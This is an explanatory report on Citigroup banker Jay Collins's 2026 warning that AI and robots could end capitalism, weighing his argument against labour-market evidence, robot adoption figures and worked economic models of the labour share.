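# Jay Collins's warning that AI could end capitalism

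## What Jay Collins said, and the terms of the argument

In March 2026 Jay Collins, a Citigroup banker who advises governments on their finances, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could bring capitalism to a "tragic end" if nobody acts. Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets and most people live by selling their work in markets. If machines can do that work more cheaply, the machines' owners keep earning while many other people can no longer sell their work, and voters may not put up with that for long.

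Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, gave a similar warning before Collins did. He predicted on a podcast in September 2025 that AI and humanoid robots would benefit the top 1% to 10% of people far more than everyone else, and that this would call for a "redistribution policy" (Fortune, 2025). Dalio's prediction was mostly about inequality, while Collins also discussed what inequality might do to the economic system and to democracy, and gave rough dates and a list of remedies.

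The evidence for what Collins said is second-hand. It comes from two machine-made summaries, *A top Citi banker warns AI could mean a 'tragic end'* and *Citi Veteran Jay Collins Discusses AI’s Future Impact on Capitalism*, both from AllMind AI, a website that condenses news for investors. The summaries are undated, a few sentences long, and inconsistent with each other in places. "Tragic end" is in quotation marks in a headline and is probably Collins's own phrase, but no other wording in the summaries can safely be attributed to him. Each summary also has a longer passage headed "Analysis", which is AllMind AI's own commentary on profit margins and which shares to buy, though it could easily be mistaken for Collins's views.

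### A banker to governments

Collins joined Citigroup in 1997 from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, after an early career in Washington that included the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank. According to Capital Link's speaker biography, *Jay Collins*, he headed global banking for central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2001 to 2005, then ran the bank's public sector group until 2011. The group's clients include central banks, finance ministries, pension funds and cities.

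Much of his best-known work was sovereign debt restructuring. A government that can no longer repay its lenders on the original terms offers to exchange their bonds for new ones with later repayment dates, lower interest or a smaller principal, and its bankers look for terms both sides can accept. Capital Link lists a $20 billion restructuring for Iraq, a $12 billion exchange offer for Argentina and $15 billion of debt exchanges for Jamaica. CFA Society New York's *Jay Collins* adds Egypt, Greece, Ukraine, Ecuador, Pakistan and Nigeria to the list of financially distressed governments he advised.

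Collins's background gives him more authority on some parts of the warning than on others. He has worked with finance ministries through debt crises, so he has probably seen how a strained budget turns into a political problem. But his biographies show no research on AI or labour markets, and he has no obvious advantage over any other well-informed person in judging how soon a robot will be able to do a warehouse worker's job.

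One of the AllMind AI summaries calls Collins Citi's "group chairman", but according to the biographies he was vice chairman of banking, capital markets and advisory, and the bank's senior banker for governments. Central Banking's *Financial services*, an award notice about Citi's work in 2025, still describes him as vice-chairman of the public sector group. But Concordia's *Jay Collins*, a page from a non-profit on whose leadership council he has served, now has the heading "Former Vice Chairman" above a biography of September 2024 in which he still holds the post. The portrait on that page has a file name dated 28 April 2026, so he probably gave up the position in the first half of 2026, perhaps soon after the warning. Concordia gives neither a leaving date nor a new post.

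The warning was also not Citigroup's house view. In a transcript that Citi (2026) published on 14 May, the strategist Dirk Willer said it was "early days" and saw very little evidence so far of AI destroying enough jobs to matter for the whole economy. Willer and Collins could both be right, because Willer was describing the data up to that spring, while much of what Collins feared lies two or three years further on. Their views conflict mainly on office work, where Collins saw the risk as immediate.

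### The warning as a chain

Put together, the two summaries give six steps. Neither summary numbers them, and the order is partly a reconstruction.

1. AI hits office jobs first, in fields such as software, finance, media and law.
2. Robots reach manual work around 2028 to 2029.
3. The top 10% take most of the early gains.
4. Work loses value.
5. Stimulus from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, loses some of its force, and the burden shifts to government taxing and spending.
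6. Unless policy changes, capitalism and democracy are at risk.

Collins favoured a phased "productivity dividend" (paying the public a share of the gains from AI) over a universal basic income (regular cash for everyone). The other remedies he favoured were public stakes in companies through state-owned investment funds, redesigned welfare programmes and a bipartisan commission of Congress. He also discussed taxes on robots, AI, assets or billionaires.

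Some steps are less clear than others. The two AllMind AI summaries differ, for example, on who the top 10% in step 3 are. One defines them by wealth and mentions that many have a net worth of about $2 million or more, while the other defines them by earnings. A retired couple with a paid-off house and a large share portfolio may be wealthy but have a modest income, while a young corporate lawyer with student debt may earn a lot but have little wealth. The difference matters because step 1 lists law, finance and software among the first fields to be disrupted, and those fields employ many of the top earners. If the top 10% are the highest earners, the same group both gains and loses, unless senior staff who direct AI systems gain at the expense of the juniors they no longer hire. If they are the wealthiest, this conflict disappears, because the gains go to people who own shares in the companies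 that make or use AI, whatever happens to their own jobs. The wealth reading fits the rest of the argument better, but that doesn't prove it is what Collins said.

The two summaries also differ on what is expected in 2028 to 2029. In one, robots disrupt blue-collar work in those years, while in the other, significant job disruption in general may arrive. The first summary also cites roughly 500,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in the United States but doesn't indicate what Collins concluded from the number. Those vacancies could weaken his argument in the short run, since a robot that fills a vacancy doesn't displace a worker.

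The argument seems to be missing a link between steps 4 and 5, which would explain why a fall in the value of work makes a central bank weaker. The natural explanation is that people who earn less buy less, so companies have fewer customers, and cheap credit does not lead a company to hire if it can spend the borrowed money on machines. AllMind AI mentions weaker consumer spending, but only in its own analysis. Collins may well have made the same argument, but the summaries of his views do not contain it, so it is fairer to treat weak demand as a link the argument needs than as one he supplied.

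Step 6 is the largest inference in the argument. A country can have lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a weak central bank, and still have private property, markets and elections. The conclusion that the system would end depends on a further political claim, either that losses on this scale would lead people to stop supporting the system, or that the winners would gain so much that they no longer needed those people's support.

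### What Collins had said before

Collins has talked about the future of capitalism before. Collins (2020), in *Financing Sustainable Development in the Context of COVID-19*, told the United Nations Economic and Social Council that the pandemic offered a chance to "re-imagine capitalism", with companies taking a longer view and answering to more people than their shareholders. The speech was about paying for development in poor countries and did not mention AI or jobs, but parts of it resemble his 2026 argument. He dismissed "rearview mirror" economic data as insufficient for the challenges ahead, and in 2026, according to AllMind AI, he argued that traditional economic indicators may become less useful. In both years he warned that social distress could destabilise politics. In the speech he also applied Michele Wucker's term "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable, high-impact threat that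 people neglect, to pandemics and climate change, and the AI shock to employment he now describes would also fit that definition.

The speech was mostly hopeful about technology. Collins acknowledged pitfalls, but argued that new technology, with enough money behind it, could make the United Nations' development goals cheaper and quicker to reach. An earlier article, *Citi Enables Financing to Support New UN Global Development Agenda* (Collins, 2015), argued that global businesses can "do well" and "do good" by working with governments. This is not the record of an opponent of capitalism. Collins has spent decades selling financial services to governments, and his use of the word "tragic" suggests that he wants capitalism to survive.

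His other public work is further from the subject. He has taught a graduate course at Georgetown University called "Sustainability, Innovation and Technology". In *Breaking Glass*, on the podcast Current Account with Clay Lowery, he discussed reforming development banks and restructuring poor countries' debts. So his earlier statements show that his worry about capitalism is sincere and long-standing, but they don't support his particular claims about AI, which need other evidence.

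### A conditional warning and a forecast

Both summaries carry an "if": the bad outcome follows *if* policymakers do not act. Even then it is something that could happen, which is weaker than something that will. This is easy to lose in retelling, and a little notation helps to keep it. Write E for the event that capitalism breaks down and A for the event that governments act in time. Then

P(E) = P(E | not A) × P(not A) + P(E | A) × P(A).

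Collins's warning is about the chance of breakdown if governments do nothing, whereas a forecast gives the overall chance. Two people can fully accept the warning and still make different forecasts, because they disagree about how likely governments are to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of breakdown is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. Someone who thinks governments are as likely to act as not should put the overall chance at 17.5%, while someone who is 90% sure they will act should put it at 7.5%.

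It also follows that the survival of capitalism would not refute Collins. If governments tax and share out the gains from AI and nothing terrible happens, he can say that they listened. A claim this hard to disprove deserves some suspicion, and the remedy is to test each link in the argument separately. Several links are ordinary forecasts that can be checked, including that robots will be displacing manual workers in large numbers by the end of 2029 and that the top tenth will take most of the early gains. If those forecasts fail, his conditional warning no longer applies, because the condition that was supposed to cause the trouble never arose.

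### Four terms

*Capital* means assets that produce income, such as machines, software, data centres, buildings and company shares. A baker's oven is capital. Economists sometimes call the baker's skill "human capital", but it is not capital in this sense because the baker cannot sell it or leave it to a child.

*Capitalism*, as defined at the start of this section, has two parts: private ownership of most productive assets, and a population that mostly lives by selling its work. A town where one family owns the bakery and twenty people draw wages from it fits both parts. If the family replaces all twenty with machines, only the first part remains. In an essay arguing for an AI dividend, the think tank Capita describes the expectation that most people will support themselves through paid labour as the "foundational assumption" of modern capitalism. Someone who cares only about ownership would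 say that Collins's bad scenario is still capitalism, and an unusually pure form of it. Much of the argument over whether AI could "end" capitalism is about which part of the definition people have in mind.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who has long studied automation, told Fortune (2026) in June, "I find all of this discussion of capitalism so brainless," meaning that it was speculative and close to fiction. He wanted people to talk instead about growing corporate power and monopoly, and about AI displacing workers and widening inequality. His objection applies to step 6 and the headline but not to the earlier steps, and his worries about displacement and inequality overlap with Collins's.

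The *labour share* is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. If a country's income is $100 and $60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60%. If machines then double the country's income to $200 while total pay rises to $80, the labour share drops to 40%, but workers as a group earn a third more than before. Step 4, that work loses value, could therefore mean that wages fall, or only that they grow more slowly than other income. Falling wages would be a calamity for most households. Wages also lag other income in ordinary booms, and whether that is dangerous depends on how far it goes and on what the owners do with their money and influence. It is unclear from the summaries which Collins meant.

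*Aggregate demand* is total spending on an economy's output by households, businesses, government and foreign buyers. In a country that makes bread and ovens, it includes a family's loaf, a bakery's new oven, the bread a state school buys for lunches and the bread sold abroad. Flour for the loaf is not counted separately, because the loaf's price already covers it. Household spending is usually the largest part, which is why lost wages sound threatening to companies that need customers. But businesses also add to demand when they buy ovens or build data centres. Total spending can therefore hold up when workers spend less, as long as others spend enough to make up the difference.

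## Which jobs AI and robots would take, and when

Collins expects AI to reach office work first, and robots to reach manual work around 2028 to 2029. Neither forecast follows directly from what the technology can do. A chatbot that drafts contracts doesn't replace a lawyer outright, because lawyers do other work too, and cheaper contracts may bring in more clients.

Economists who study automation therefore usually start from tasks. In the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine displaces workers from some of them. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and the employer may need more people for the remaining tasks. It can also create new work, such as checking what a chatbot has written. Employment can rise or fall, depending on which effect is largest.

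### A job with ten tasks

Suppose an accounting firm prepares yearly accounts for small businesses. Each set consists of ten one-hour tasks at $40 each, so a set costs $400. The firm sells 1,000 sets a year, which takes 10,000 hours of work. AI then takes over four of the tasks at $10 each. A set now needs six hours of human work and costs $280, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers.

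If customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only 6,000 hours, a cut of 40%. To keep all its accountants busy it would have to sell 1,667 sets. Whether it can depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Writing ε for this number and assuming it is constant,

hours = 6 × 1,000 × (280/400)^(−ε).

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Sets sold | Hours of human work | Change in hours |
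|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 7,171 | −28% |
| 1 | 1,429 | 8,571 | −14% |
| 1.43 | 1,667 | 10,000 | none |
| 2 | 2,041 | 12,245 | +22% |

A business needs only one set of yearly accounts, however cheap they are, so these accountants would probably lose work. Software may be different, since many small companies would commission programs they can't afford today if prices fell. If the firm has no serious competitors and keeps charging $400, its sales stay the same, hours fall to 6,000 and the owners keep the saving.

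New tasks don't always help workers, who gain most when customers are willing to pay for the added work. Suppose each set needs an extra hour of checking, which raises its cost to $320. Total hours rise from 7,171 to 7,826 with an elasticity of 0.5, but fall from 12,245 to 10,938 with an elasticity of 2, because the higher price drives too many customers away.

The more tasks AI takes, the more sales must rise to make up for the lost work. If AI does nine of the ten tasks at $10 each, a set costs $130, and sales must rise tenfold for people to work the same number of hours. If it does all ten, no increase in sales brings back any accounting work. So the amount of work left for people depends heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks and whether people find new ones. The later steps in Collins's argument require AI to do nearly all the tasks in a large part of the economy, but most of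 the evidence so far comes from jobs where it does some of them.

### Office work

The largest body of recent US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far a language model could in principle do or speed up their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

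Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment rose about 6% across the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of job displacement across the economy. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them at a higher rate than before. The gap for young workers is growing, however. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.

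The best evidence that AI caused the fall in young people's employment comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the model, and not in those where users mostly treat it as an aid. This association weakens steadily with age, as one would expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience.

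There are also reasons for doubt, most of which the researchers give themselves. Without controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to about 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could mean that something else has hurt graduate jobs, or that AI mostly affects graduate jobs, in which case the control removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The gap is also wider in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys.

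*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another problem, the timing of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed jobs were already on different paths around the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain the widening.

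A Danish study comes closer to testing AI itself, because it separates employers who adopted chatbots from those who didn't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The 11 occupations they studied include software developers, financial advisers, journalists and legal professionals, and nearly match Collins's list. They compared changes in pay and hours among adopters with changes among similar non-adopters. The difference was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects above 2%. They also found no significant effect in any single occupation.

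Early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in those that didn't. This weakens the case that AI caused the American decline. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

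The Danish comparison also has weaknesses. About 40% of workers in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, which makes the two groups less distinct. An employer that has not adopted AI might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve. The data end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions, so they don't cover the later agents that carry out long pieces of work alone.

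*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews the conflicting studies, reports a contrary result from the United States. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. They inferred adoption from job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements show who uses a general-purpose chatbot. The two results are hard to reconcile without newer data that measure adoption directly.

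A decline in one set of jobs also won't make young people unemployed if they find other work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant increase in unemployment, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The survey covers far fewer young graduates than a payroll database, so it could miss a modest effect, but it would probably have shown a collapse in employment.

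The United States may also have a broader shortfall of white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that work on employment, that the country has 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend implies. The groups attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and name high interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes. The size of the gap depends heavily on which years are used to set the trend. White-collar jobs have also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, and that fall is harder to dismiss.

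Collins's first step therefore looks partly right. Young people are finding it harder to get into office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. The evidence doesn't show experienced lawyers, bankers or programmers losing their jobs in large numbers.

### Unemployment and the layoff counts

The national figures show no wave of job losses, but not all of them are good. US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026) to 4.0% in November. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000 people. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so a weak job market can lower the rate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News'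 *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Analysts disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people. His reading implies that AI has displaced few workers. But the unemployment rate isn't enough to show whether that is true, because it leaves out graduates who take worse jobs and older workers who retire early.

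Layoff announcements seem to be more direct evidence. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count includes only announced layoffs that the company itself attributed to AI. It averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

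A company's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence of AI's effect, because it can overstate or understate it. Executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than falling sales or earlier over-hiring. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has argued that AI served as a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Companies also don't announce the vacancies they decide not to advertise, and the payroll studies suggest that most of any effect is in those missing hires. Goldman's model put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs.

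The monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are another reason for caution. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable in those months, so the count must largely reflect a few big announcements and what companies chose to say about them. Andy Challenger of the same firm also pointed out that companies can cut a job to fund AI even when AI doesn't do the work. A company that fires staff to pay for data centres hasn't automated their jobs, and such cuts could stop when the spending does.

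Low layoffs today may also be a poor guide to the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. A manager who could run a department with fewer people may put off the cuts while business is good. If Briggs is right, the low layoffs of 2026 are weaker evidence against Collins than they seem, and his first step won't be properly tested until the economy shrinks.

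### Robots and the 2028 to 2029 date

Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, including about 34,000 in the United States. Most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement. For Collins's date to be right, robots would have to switch between tasks in buildings designed for people. Makers of humanoid robots are trying to build machines that can do this.

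One of the better documented trials took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure, which made the robots, reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of running. That is about 72 parts an hour over the equivalent of 31 forty-hour weeks. The robots did real factory work, but only one task, which in the ten-task example would leave nine still to be automated.

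Reliability matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a dropped part can stop a production line. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that places 99% of them correctly makes about seven mistakes in a ten-hour shift, and someone has to be there to fix them. Errors also add up over longer jobs. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 20 steps finishes all of them only 82% of the time (0.99^20), but at 99.9% per step it finishes 98% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore remove the need for someone to watch the robot, which is one reason to expect adoption to be slow at first and then quick.

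In early 2024 Goldman Sachs put the cost of making a humanoid robot at $30,000 to $150,000, and it has probably fallen since. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year, or $30,000 a year in total. If it works at 60% of the speed of a person who costs $50,000 a year, it costs the same as the person for the same output. If every five robots also need a human supervisor who costs $50,000, the robot's cost for one person's output rises to about $67,000. If the robots run for two shifts, with a supervisor on each, that cost falls to about $42,000. On these invented numbers, robots would become cheaper than people in places that run around the clock, such as large warehouses, well before they did in a small workshop.

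US manufacturers employ roughly 12.5 million people. To replace one in twenty of them by the end of 2029, at one robot per worker, companies would need about 200,000 additional robots a year, around six times as many as they installed in 2024. Robot production can grow that fast, and a robot that works two shifts could replace more than one person. But manufacturing is only part of manual work, and plumbing or roofing is harder to automate than a production line.

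So far the AI boom has created manual jobs. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Rainey reports that in November 2026 manufacturers added 13,000 jobs and construction companies 8,000, while transport and warehousing firms cut 13,000. One month of data can't show that robots contributed to the cuts. Robots could plausibly disrupt some warehouses and factories by 2029, but to disrupt blue-collar work in general by then, they would have to be installed much faster than the installation figures show.

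### Half a million vacancies

Collins's figure of roughly 500,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs is about right for January 2026 but somewhat high for the months around it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings* (2026), manufacturers had 426,000 openings in October 2025, 389,000 in November, 426,000 in December, 510,000 in January and 439,000 in February, an average of 438,000. The January number was probably the latest available when Collins spoke.

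These numbers come from a survey of employers, so they move around by chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings estimated rate and level changes* (2026) puts the smallest statistically significant change in manufacturing openings from April to May at 86,000. Openings rose by 33,000 between those months, which may be noise. The jump to 510,000 in January and the drop in February may also be noise by the same threshold. It would be safer to describe openings as between 400,000 and 500,000.

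Vacancies limit displacement only if robots can do the vacant jobs. A robot that loads parts doesn't help a factory that is short of electricians, and it may displace someone who already loads parts. Even if robots could do every vacant job, the 440,000 openings equal only 3% or 4% of manufacturing jobs, so robots would fill them quickly if they spread as Collins expects. Many openings also come from ordinary turnover, and employers would fill them within weeks, so a robot that takes one leaves job-seekers with one fewer job to apply for. The young office workers in the payroll data face much the same problem.

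### Collins and his own bank

Citigroup's economists are more hopeful than Collins about jobs. Citi's *The Ripple Effect of AI on the Global Job Market* (2026), a podcast with its chief economist Nathan Sheets, predicts that AI may raise productivity more than the internet did and will create new kinds of work, though it may hit entry-level positions. Collins agrees with that last point, which fits the payroll evidence.

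In Citi's *A Jevons Job Market* (2026), the strategist Adam Pickett bases his optimism on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. The bottom row of the accounting table shows the same effect for labour, where cheaper output attracts so many customers that employment grows. As evidence, Pickett cites job advertisements for software engineers and customer service staff, which had picked up faster than advertisements in general even though many people expected AI to hit both groups hard.

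That argument is reasonable as long as people do part of the work. Each steam engine still burned some coal, however cheap coal power became. An AI system that does all ten tasks requires no accountant, so the paradox doesn't apply in the case that worries Collins most. Pickett also had doubts, because quits and firings had risen in some of the same sectors and fewer of the many new American businesses planned to employ anyone.

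Citi's forecasts for robots are bolder. Its December 2024 study of AI-driven machines predicted about 1.3 billion of them by 2035 and about 4 billion by 2050. These totals include robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving vehicles, so they aren't a count of replaced workers, and they don't confirm a turning point in 2028 or 2029. Still, Collins is no more enthusiastic about robots than his employer is.

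Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, takes a position between the two. In an interview for Sito (2026), *2 AI races shaping future of banking*, she said AI would probably cause some job dislocation and create new positions, but the transition might not be perfectly timed. People who lose their jobs before the new ones exist can go a long time without pay. The Next Web's *Citi boss Jane Fraser says 2 AI races will decide banking's future* (2026) reports that Fraser also recalled photocopying microfiche and faxing it to New York as a young analyst. The analyst's job survived the loss of that task, but banks hired beginners partly to do such work.

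Citigroup cut 3,500 technology jobs in Shanghai and Dalian in 2025. The Next Web presents the cuts as a sign that AI has begun to displace workers, but it also describes them as part of a global cost-cutting drive, so they are weak evidence of AI's effect. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI could eliminate up to 400,000 European banking jobs by 2030. If that estimate proves right, Collins will have been more accurate about finance than his colleagues.

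### How fast full automation could come

Forecasters disagree far more about the next ten years than about the last three. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two predictions that show the range. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. With unemployment at 4.0%, the rise has not come as early as Amodei said it could, but his forecast runs until 2030.

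A newer disagreement is between Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

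Part of the gap exists because the predictions are about different things. An AI that matches the best experts may still need years to take over their jobs, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to agree, and someone has to build the robots. In Goldman's latest figures, only a quarter of US workplaces used AI, though adoption was higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof more easily than anyone can check a robot's roof repair.

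For Collins's warning to hold, automation would only have to disrupt a lot of work by 2029, not replace all of it. If Patel is right, office jobs could be in danger very soon, including those of experienced workers, who have been safe so far according to the payroll studies. Erdil's median estimate would give governments well over a decade before machines could do everything, though young people looking for their first job might feel the effects sooner.

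## How income moves from wages to owners

Automation can change who receives an economy's income even if nobody loses a job. Collins expected work to lose value and the top 10% to take most of the early gains. Whether that happens depends on how companies divide their income between their workers and the owners of the machines, software and buildings.

### More machines per worker

Economists study this division with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from given amounts of capital and labour. A common one is

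Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital contributes, and r, which is at most 1, sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, companies increase the number of machines per worker by about s%.

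In a competitive market, employers keep hiring until one more worker would add only as much output as that worker costs. The wage, w, is then

w = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r),

and the labour share is wL/Y.

Suppose a = 0.4 and the economy has one unit of capital and one of labour. Output is 1, the wage is 0.6 and the labour share is 60%. Capital per worker then rises from 1 to 4. If s = 2 (so r = 0.5), output rises to (0.4 × √4 + 0.6)² = 1.96. The wage rises by 40%, to 0.6 × √1.96 = 0.84, but the labour share falls to 0.84/1.96, or about 43%. If s = 0.5 (so r = −1), output rises to 1/(0.4/4 + 0.6) = 1.43, the wage roughly doubles to 1.22 and the labour share rises to about 86%.

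| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Output | Wage | Change in wage | Labour share | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra capital | 1.00 | 0.60 | | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.22 | +104% | 86% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.04 | +74% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.84 | +40% | 43% | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 2.20 | 0.60 | none | 27% | 1.60 |

When the elasticity is low, machines are of little use without people to run them. A bakery with four ovens and one baker has too many ovens, so the baker can demand high pay, and the owners earn half as much from all four ovens as they used to earn from one. When the elasticity is high, the ovens need very little labor, and extra ovens keep earning money for their owners.

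Pay can therefore rise even as the labour share falls. With s = 2 and 100 units of capital per worker, the labour share is only 13%, but the wage is 4.6 times its starting level. Extra capital never lowers the wage in this formula. The worst case is the bottom row, where machines and people are perfect substitutes and the wage stays the same while the owners' income quadruples.

Most estimates from past decades put s below 1, though some are higher. If the low estimates are right, adding more machines of the existing kinds should have raised the labour share. But the US labour share has fallen a long way since 2000, so something else must have pushed it down. One possible cause is that machines have taken over tasks people used to do.

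### How automation can lower pay

The worked example held *a* constant, so the new machines did the same kinds of work as the old ones. Automation raises *a*. With one unit each of capital and labour, a rise in *a* from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves output at 1 but cuts the wage by 17%, from 0.6 to 0.5.

If machines take over a sixth of people's work at about the same cost, the economy produces about as much as before, but the money for those tasks goes to the machines' owners instead of the workers. Even if all the displaced workers find other work, they compete for the remaining tasks and push down pay there. Economists call automation that saves so little "so-so" automation. Self-checkout is an example, because customers do the scanning and the shop saves only a little.

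The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the labour share drops from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep the average wage the same. So a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can harm wages more than one that is far cheaper, because it replaces as much work but adds less output.

Investors can also undo some of the damage. If machines earn unusually high returns, investors build more of them until returns fall back to normal, and the added machines make the remaining workers more productive. In standard economic theory, the whole productivity gain eventually goes to wages, but this could take many years if chips, electricity or building sites are scarce.

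### The estimate of a 15-point fall

In September 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told an audience at Harvard that in an extreme case labour's share of income would fall by about 15 percentage points, from 60 cents of each dollar. That would leave about 45 cents, a fall of a quarter. A Chinese-language account of the event, 赵 (2026), *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, in places gives the fall as 15%, which would leave 51 cents.

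The number comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-wrote. The paper uses a version of the task model in which AI can take over only "cognitive" work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The researchers ran the model with three sets of assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely companies use it.

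| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Owners' income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

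The changes in GDP, wages and owners' income are relative to an economy without AI.

In the extreme case, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to about 45%. AI does 30% of the work that people used to do, and in 90% of those cases it replaces the person instead of assisting, so 27% of people's work shifts to capital. At the old prices, that work was worth 0.27 × 60, or about 16 percentage points of national income. AI cuts its cost by more than half, but companies need different tasks in fairly fixed proportions, so they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Their spending on it shrinks by a third, to about 11 points, which brings capital's share to 40 + 11 = 51%. AI also increases demand for machines so much that the cost of renting them rises by 16%, which lifts capital's share to about 55%.

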